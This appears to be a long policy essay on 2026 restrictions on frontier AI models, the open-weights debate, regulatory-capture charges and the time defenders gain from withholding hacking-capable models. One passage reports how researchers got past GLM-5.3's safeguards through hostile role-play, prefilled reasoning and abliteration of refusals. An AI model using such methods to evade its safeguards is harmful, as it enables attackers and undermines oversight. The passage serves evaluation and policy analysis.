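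There was even less published evidence for this restriction. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model's strongest version fell below the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI cited the uncertainty of such tests as a safety reason for a phased release, but it did not say that this required a government-approved customer list.

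OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no known legal order compelled it. But the company agreed to cooperate two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's best models offline. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

The limited launch lasted 13 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman didn't specify what OpenAI had changed in response to the government's tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

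### The trusted partner list

The executive order made joint selection of partners part of a voluntary scheme, but by mid-July it was hard to tell how voluntary this was. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government was dictating who could use the most advanced models, including through Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the same report, more cautiously describes government approval of partners as a possible result of the new arrangements.

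Membership is valuable, since a bank on the list can repair its systems with a model that its competitors don't yet have. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned clients that the government might ask partners for sensitive information and continuing collaboration. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America, and reports that people outside the administration didn't know how the programme worked.

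The White House met its 1 August deadline for the review framework, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large developers had read it by then. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that most open-source developers hadn't had the chance, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. Whatever officials intended, secrecy favours the developers who are already ahead, because a company that knows the rules can design its tests and schedule its launch around them.

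By December the administration had also reached a separate voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This mostly addresses misalignment, so the controls don't determine who should get access to a model that hacks only when a user tells it to.

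### Who should decide

The best argument for the officials is that Anthropic itself had judged the unguarded model too dangerous for the public, and so had conceded that a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would be a security problem. The Center for AI Safety argues that if users could easily get past those safeguards, the risk might be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology. Officials can also reverse a suspension, but they may not be able to undo a successful attack on a power grid. That difference justifies acting before all the evidence is in, but the justification weakens as officials get more time to examine the evidence and still don't publish a finding.

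Sacks has argued that Anthropic's warnings brought the scrutiny on the company. They probably contributed, since the executive order came soon after Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 in much milder terms and still had to limit its launch. And if the warnings were accurate, the scrutiny was a reasonable response to them. The danger in Sacks's argument is that developers may learn to publish less about what their models can do. Sacks also warned in July, according to Reporter.gr, that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead in AI, and called it worrying that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot came close to the best American ones.

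Altman accepted government testing as long as the process was understandable. He objected to permanent customer-by-customer approval, which OpenAI said kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners. OpenAI loses sales when the government limits its customers, but people who don't sell models supported its complaint about defenders. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the June shutdown reckless. Krikorian reported that a single Firefox release from Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview.

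His other figures make it less clear how much harm a short shutdown does. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97. At that rate, most defenders had far more known flaws than they could repair, so 18 days without new ones may not have hurt them much. But a model can also help write the repairs.

Foreign users had a different complaint, because under the letter they all counted as a risk. A German manufacturer or an Australian ministry that had built Fable 5 into its work would have lost it on a Friday night, through a decision it had no say in. The possibility of such a loss gives foreign governments and firms a strong reason to want a second supplier, or a model they can run themselves. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call a restricted model and work out which foreign employees could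 reach it.

Few of the critics wanted to leave these decisions to developers. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Krikorian asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest decisions and an independent check. Developers' own restrictions also lack most of these safeguards. For example, a customer whom Anthropic left out of Glasswing could not appeal.

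### Fit and expiry

The June letter's restrictions were poorly matched to the danger. As written, they would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British engineer who was repairing hospital software. The letter excluded people by nationality because export control law works that way, but nationality has little to do with whether someone is a hacker. The letter also did not cover other models that, on Anthropic's evidence, could do the same things. Yet it covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had no need to get around safeguards because Anthropic had already lifted them for those users. If Commerce wanted to keep the underlying ability away from foreign spies, including Mythos 5 would make more sense, but the Amazon report would be largely irrelevant.

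Anthropic's own limits fit the safety concern better. Its classifiers screened all users' requests for hacking, and it chose the Glasswing partners largely because of the software they maintained.

The government had interests besides public safety. According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. The NSA would benefit if foreigners couldn't use the same model to defend themselves. The Defense Department had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use. There is no direct evidence that the NSA's interest or the dispute affected the June letter, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the government wasn't only punishing Anthropic.

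The executive order fits the danger better than the letter did, because it covers models that reach a measured level of hacking ability, whoever makes them. The level is classified. It makes sense to keep the test exercises secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners.

The government's early access is limited to 30 days, which is a more definite end point than any Anthropic offered for Mythos Preview. No similar limit applies to the next stage, when only trusted partners have the model. The June letter had no known end condition. Six days after it, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what would lead him to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Officials had told Anthropic privately that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with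 their concerns. Anthropic's promise to release a model like Mythos Preview once its safeguards were good enough was similar, but Anthropic made that promise in public.

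## Do the stated reasons for closing and opening models follow commercial interest?

For the most part, companies that sell access to models say closed models are safer, and companies that gain when models are free say open ones are. This is what we would expect if developers chose their safety arguments to suit their business. Nvidia, whose chips run other companies' models, says open weights strengthen security, while Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, warns about them.

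Meta and OpenAI provide better evidence than a comparison between companies, since each has changed how openly it releases its models and explained why. Differences between companies could reflect either commercial interest or sincere belief, because people who fear powerful AI may have chosen to work where it stays closed.

### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. That July it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and build products on it. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that applied only to its largest rivals.

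Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case for this policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models are safer because many outsiders can inspect them, and that closing them wouldn't keep them from hostile states, which could steal the weights. He also gave business reasons. Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules and didn't want to depend on another company's technology again. Meta also didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little.

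In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible. On 30 July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He repeated the safety concern to investors the same day, but also said that some models had grown too big for most outsiders to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. He said his thinking had not changed much.

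He cited no test results in either place. Meta was then spending heavily to recruit researchers for a new superintelligence lab, and a company that has spent that much on a model has more to lose by giving it away.

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under a licence that allows almost any use. In October it published Muse Spark Open, shortly after launching a more advanced closed model called Muse Wonder. According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons.

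Meta's conduct in October looks like a cautious staged release, but also like a company giving away an outdated product. The Indian Express notes that three Chinese open-weight models beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so publishing it probably added little danger, but Meta also gave up little by doing so. Meta released no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge whether security required keeping it closed. Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, a worry that also applies to Muse Wonder.

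### What large firms gain from openness

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness can strengthen the largest technology companies. Anyone can download an open model, but a few firms control most of the computing power, data and skilled staff needed to build one or run it at scale. The publisher benefits when outsiders improve its model for nothing and learn to use its tools. PyTorch, a free programming library that began at Meta, became a standard in AI research this way. Companies can also point to openness when they ask for lighter regulation.

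Muse Spark Open illustrates several of these gains. Google and Amazon offer it through their cloud services, which earn money from the computers even when the model is free. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States, and expects Chinese developers to use Meta's model. Governments may value such dependence as much as companies do. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, raised the possibility on a 2025 Lawfare podcast that China would use open weights to spread its technology and make other countries dependent on it.

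Openness can still benefit users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of its records, even if Amazon profits from someone else's copy. Widder, West and Whittaker's argument is better read as a warning against treating a free model as proof of generosity. It implies that a company's motives for opening a model need as much scrutiny as its motives for closing one.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

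On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy wasn't its highest priority.

OpenAI had defended keeping its models closed for years, but wavered once a competitor gave away R1, a model close to OpenAI's best. No new safety finding explains the timing, so a sceptic would conclude that commercial interest drove the change. But R1 had weakened both OpenAI's commercial reason for secrecy and its safety reason. Once a strong model is public, publishing another of about the same strength adds less risk.

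In March, OpenAI announced plans for an open model, and in July Altman postponed it for more safety tests. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, after the worst-case study found that it fell below the "High" threshold. Two days later, the company launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The free model therefore competed mostly with products OpenAI was about to improve on. The tests could still have stopped the release, and Altman's delay suggests the company took that possibility seriously.

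A year later OpenAI signed a public letter defending open weights. Within weeks its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with strong hacking skills would make cyber threats grow faster, and he linked to the launch page of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI). The two statements are compatible, since a company can oppose a ban on all open models and still fear one of them. Both also suited OpenAI, which wanted fewer government limits and competed with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer.

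### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter from 25 companies in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot that nearly matched the best American models at much lower cost. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

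Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and fix faults. It adds that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and it asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

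*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) lists what the signatories of the open-weights letter stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Replit, which builds a programming product on other companies' models, gets cheaper suppliers. OpenAI had just been through a government-controlled launch and had reason to fear more intervention. Amazon also signed, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon also rents out the computers on which people run open models.

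Explanations like these do little to support the charge of self-interest, because one could be found whether the companies signed or refused. A ban on Chinese open models would have removed cheap competition for OpenAI and Google, so their signatures went against one plain commercial interest. Had they refused to sign, critics could have cited that interest instead. Signing was also easy, since it didn't oblige anyone to publish a model.

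### Why Anthropic didn't sign

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, and that Google and OpenAI still depend on the same closed business model. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its sales. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

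Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defence. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years. He called instead for controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He opposed a ban that would have helped Anthropic, which is evidence against the crudest version of the charge. But the three measures he supports would also help the company. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its product.

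The testing rule applies to everyone, but it would affect hosted and downloadable models differently. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model that lets an amateur break into a hospital's network. A hosted model could pass with its classifiers on, while the same weights would fail as a download without them. The rule would then keep the most capable models closed without mentioning open weights. That could be protectionism or sound policy, depending on whether the test measures a real danger and who sets the pass mark.

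### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting it. He argued that their warnings of catastrophe would lead governments to suppress open models and leave a few companies in control of AI. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had used Claude, he told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were frightening the public with dubious studies. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, had made a similar charge. In a remark that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes, he said that companies that would rather not compete with open source wanted governments to require licences for large models.

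In August 2026 David Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. He said a regulator would create queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The investor Gavin Baker added a second-hand story that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the story nonsense.

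Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt developers below a certain revenue or training cost. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Exempting small firms is a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about the competitors that worry Anthropic most, because developers of frontier open models are rarely small. Z.ai, for example, would be too large to benefit, since its annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion by July, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*.

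Kahn defends AI regulation by comparing it to food safety rules, which large restaurant chains cope with more easily than family businesses. He argues that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules. He is right that rules can favour big firms and still be worth having, but the comparison is less reassuring about competition in frontier AI, which already has only a handful of firms.

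The accusers also have commercial interests. LeCun worked for a company that was giving its models away, Sacks is a technology investor, and Baker's firm, Atreides Management, had signed the July letter. Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake, so it is more useful to weigh their evidence than to disregard them.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and advertised its hacking ability. By the company's own figures, the model narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but trailed it at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

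Z.ai also held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai had good commercial reasons to keep the delay short, since it was using a permissive licence to attract as many developers as possible. It also said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it cannot check who is using a downloaded copy.

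Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what attackers could do. They presented its arrival as what Anthropic had anticipated when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

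The researchers got past the safeguards 64% of the time by telling the model to play a hostile agent, and 92% of the time by writing the start of its reasoning for it. They also cut the refusal rate to 6% with "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* was sceptical of the claim. It pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing, and that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The need for computing power would stop a lone amateur more easily than a criminal group that can rent the machines.

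DeepLearning.AI's article gave a different reason for calm, which was that American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models without safeguards reached it on an average of 20. This is good evidence against treating all open models as equally dangerous, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is safe. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Kimi K3 also scored zero, while GLM-5.3 took full control of programs in 4% of tasks.

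Z.ai had a reason to rate GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly because it was selling the model, and Anthropic had one because it was warning about it, so their agreement is less persuasive. CAISI, which sells no models, published its own assessment on 17 September and also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's warning is therefore well supported on the question of the model's ability.

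The report's criticism of Z.ai's safeguards should be read more carefully. According to Tom's Hardware, the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. The role-play result points to weak refusal training, but abliteration works on open models generally, so the abliteration result is an objection to publishing any model this capable. That objection may be correct, and it is also the conclusion that best suits a company that sells only closed models.

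### Concentration of power

Some defenders of openness would reject closure even if developers' motives were pure. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that licensing powerful models, though meant to prevent one catastrophe, would create the conditions for another. He reasoned that whoever has a model deemed too powerful for the public would hold extraordinary power over everyone else. The developer's staff could retrain it and use it without limits, while the public would get only the access the developer allowed. People who want power would then try to gain control of the developer or the agency that regulates it.

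Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change also considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thinks open weights only partly solve this because people still need expensive computers to train and run the models. Howard's argument still partly holds, because a thousand organisations that can afford the computers are a better check on a developer than none.

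The standard reply is that open release gives up control permanently, whereas a government can still force a company to share a closed model later. GovAI, a research institute quoted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepted that open source had usually done more good than harm but thought some highly capable models might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. This reply is strongest where one release could do severe damage, as with biological weapons. It is weaker as a general rule because a company's power can also be hard to reverse. A company that used an exclusive model to dominate several industries might be able to resist any later demand to share it.

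Public oversight of closed models could address some of Howard's concern without releasing the weights, though he also worries about the overseers. Developers that ask the public to accept closed models on safety grounds should therefore explain who can overrule them.

### What the pattern can prove

| Company | Position on open weights | Safety or public reason given | Commercial interest | Costly act |
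|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publishes some models, keeps the most advanced closed | Openness improves safety (2024); security limits it (2026) | Cheap models help its apps, but its best model is now expensive to give away | None clear |
| OpenAI | Publishes a weaker model, keeps its flagships closed | Access is good, but some abilities need control | Sells hosted access and wants less government control | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
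| Anthropic | Keeps Claude closed, opposes a ban | Dangerous abilities can't be recalled | Sells hosted access | Delayed the first Claude in 2022; refused Pentagon demands |
| Nvidia | Favours open weights | Outsiders can inspect and defend | More people running models buy more chips | None clear |
| Z.ai | Publishes its main models | Small defenders need access | Free weights attract developers | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks |

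Every company in the table holds a position that suits its business. The costly acts show that some of them will lose money over a stated principle, although the acts vary in relevance. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over its principles, but little evidence of whether releasing Claude's weights publicly would be dangerous.

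A company's beliefs can shape its business, as well as the reverse. Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they had a product, and people with that worry would naturally build a company around hosted access. But motives are hard to infer from access decisions mainly because a model's commercial value and its danger tend to rise together. A company most wants to sell its new frontier model, which is also the model most likely to have an untested ability. Both reasons for restricting access fade when competitors catch up, so a developer that cared only about safety and one that cared only about money might close and open many of the same models.

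Old models are a better test of whether companies withhold weights for safety or for commercial reasons. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has never published any Claude model's weights, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's. Freely downloadable models surpassed GPT-3 and the 2023 versions of Claude long ago, so fear of misuse can hardly explain why their weights are still private. Publishing them might reveal training methods or take staff time, but those are ordinary business reasons. Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, and Anthropic could provide one by publishing the weights of an early Claude model.

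## Does restricting access lower the risk?

Nobody can observe how much harm a wider release would have caused, so researchers cannot tell how much harm a restriction prevented. They can measure how long other developers take to match the model's abilities and what defenders get done before then. For hacking, the best-documented danger, withholding a model seems to give defenders a few extra months, which they have used to find far more flaws than they could fix. Restricting outside access does little to prevent harm the model could do while its own developer is running it.

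### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people disagreed about the dangers of open-weight models partly because they were answering different questions. They proposed assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia's information about a pathogen adds very little marginal risk.

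Their framework has six steps. The right-hand column gives their answers for one threat, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | What an analyst has to establish | Answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Serious, because attackers need only one flaw and free tools already help them |
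| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own use of the tools |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders could respond | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Assumptions | What the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

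Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached a different answer for faked sexual images of real people. Open image models made it much easier for amateurs to produce such images, and had already harmed victims. But the models could run on a phone or a laptop, and so many copies existed that nobody could stop them from spreading. The researchers recommended acting against models tailored to this purpose and against the images themselves. A high marginal risk therefore justifies restricting a model only if the restriction comes before the ability is widespread.

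They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe. A fair comparison takes into account that closed models' safeguards sometimes fail.

If developers apply the framework one release at a time, it has the same weakness as GPT-2's staged release. Each step seems to add little risk, but many steps together may add a lot.

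The 2024 answer on hacking, in the fourth row, is also out of date because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build working exploits. The sixth row matters even more for access restrictions. The paper is favorable to open models, but its reassuring answer there relied on the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers, an advantage that Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant to give them.

### The case for caution

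A few months before that paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. With ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can find a fault and share a repair. Seger and colleagues gave four reasons to expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable:

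- Attackers can disable a model's safeguards and train it to do new harmful things.
- Access to the weights helps them discover weaknesses they would otherwise have missed.
- Faults in a model take a lot of time and money to study, and often have no simple repair.
- A developer that finds a repair can't make everyone with a copy install it.

They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They recommended keeping some later models closed "at least initially", until society was more resilient and safeguards were better. This is an argument for delay, which implies that the restrictions should end.

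Kapoor and colleagues counted the paper's treatment of hacking among the six incomplete analyses. That is a fair comment on the evidence, but a forecast about models that don't exist yet can hardly include measurements of the harm they add. The disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what. A developer required to show added harm before restricting a model may not have the evidence until after the weights are public, but letting developers rely on plausible forecasts would allow them to restrict almost anything.

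Both papers are mainly about misuse. Limiting who can use a model has much less effect on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls malfunctions.

### How far behind open models are

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can download an equally capable one. Researchers estimate this lag by finding when closed models first reached an open model's score. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives an earlier estimate of about three months for October 2025.

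The lag has usually been longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short exercises, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the simulated attack on a company network that AISI had also used for Claude Mythos Preview, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks to estimate GLM-5.3's lag.

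| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

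These figures are rough. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

An average lag is a poor guide to when a particular ability will spread. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which came next, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a much smaller gap in exploit building than the results available in July had suggested. Kumari reports that in one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several flaws in a browser's engine and combined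 them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Even so, Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible, since a model can match another on one benchmark and trail it across many. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise on hacking tasks. Such training can close the gap in one dangerous skill faster than the general lag suggests.

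Open models can also be cheaper to use. AISI reported that one long attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a somewhat weaker model may be able to afford many more attempts.

### The time a restriction buys

Defenders keep their head start until the developer lifts the restriction, an equally capable model becomes freely available, or attackers get into the restricted model some other way, perhaps with a stolen login.

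Suppose a developer withholds a model for eight months but gives it to defenders on the first day, and an equivalent open-weight model appears after four months. Defenders then get a head start of at most four months over attackers, however long the restriction lasts. If criminals steal a defender's login after three months, the head start falls to three months. If it also takes a month to check a flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair, defenders have to find the flaw in the first two months. During the last four months, the restriction still excludes people who would have used the withheld model, but attackers can download the open-weight one.

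Mythos Preview provides real dates for this calculation. Anthropic gave the model to its partners on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, so defenders had a little under five months before the open model was available. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in September that comparably capable models "have now arrived". If Barry's index is the better guide, GLM-5.3 hadn't fully caught up and defenders kept some of their lead. But the lead may have shrunk much earlier if attackers could get past Fable 5's classifiers, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

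Restricting a model can also affect how soon an equivalent appears. Without access, rivals can't train on the model's answers, which may slow them down. But announcing what the model can do shows everyone that it is possible. Bruce Schneier writes in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, on Schneier on Security, that after the Mythos announcement, open-source programmers rushed to build better harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. He thinks they largely succeeded in getting similar results from other models.

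### What defenders did with the time

In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff considered the rate of false alarms lower than that of human testers.

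Mozilla has the best results on repairs. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argued that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But early access to Mythos Preview doesn't fully account for the change, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes both to more capable models and to Mozilla's much better techniques for using them.

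Mozilla also has paid staff who can repair its own product, whereas much open-source software depends on volunteers. Anthropic was scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches, which covered 281 projects. The latest figures are in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written when Glasswing was almost five months old.

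| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |

By September, maintainers had patched about 1.6% of the possible flaws. That percentage understates the project's progress, because many of the findings were minor and some were probably false. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. On that basis, Anthropic expected its open-source findings to include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Between May and September, maintainers patched about 20 flaws a week. At that rate, patching 3,900 would take more than three years.

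Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic was also probably missing some unannounced patches. But it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By September, the 90-day explanation was much weaker.

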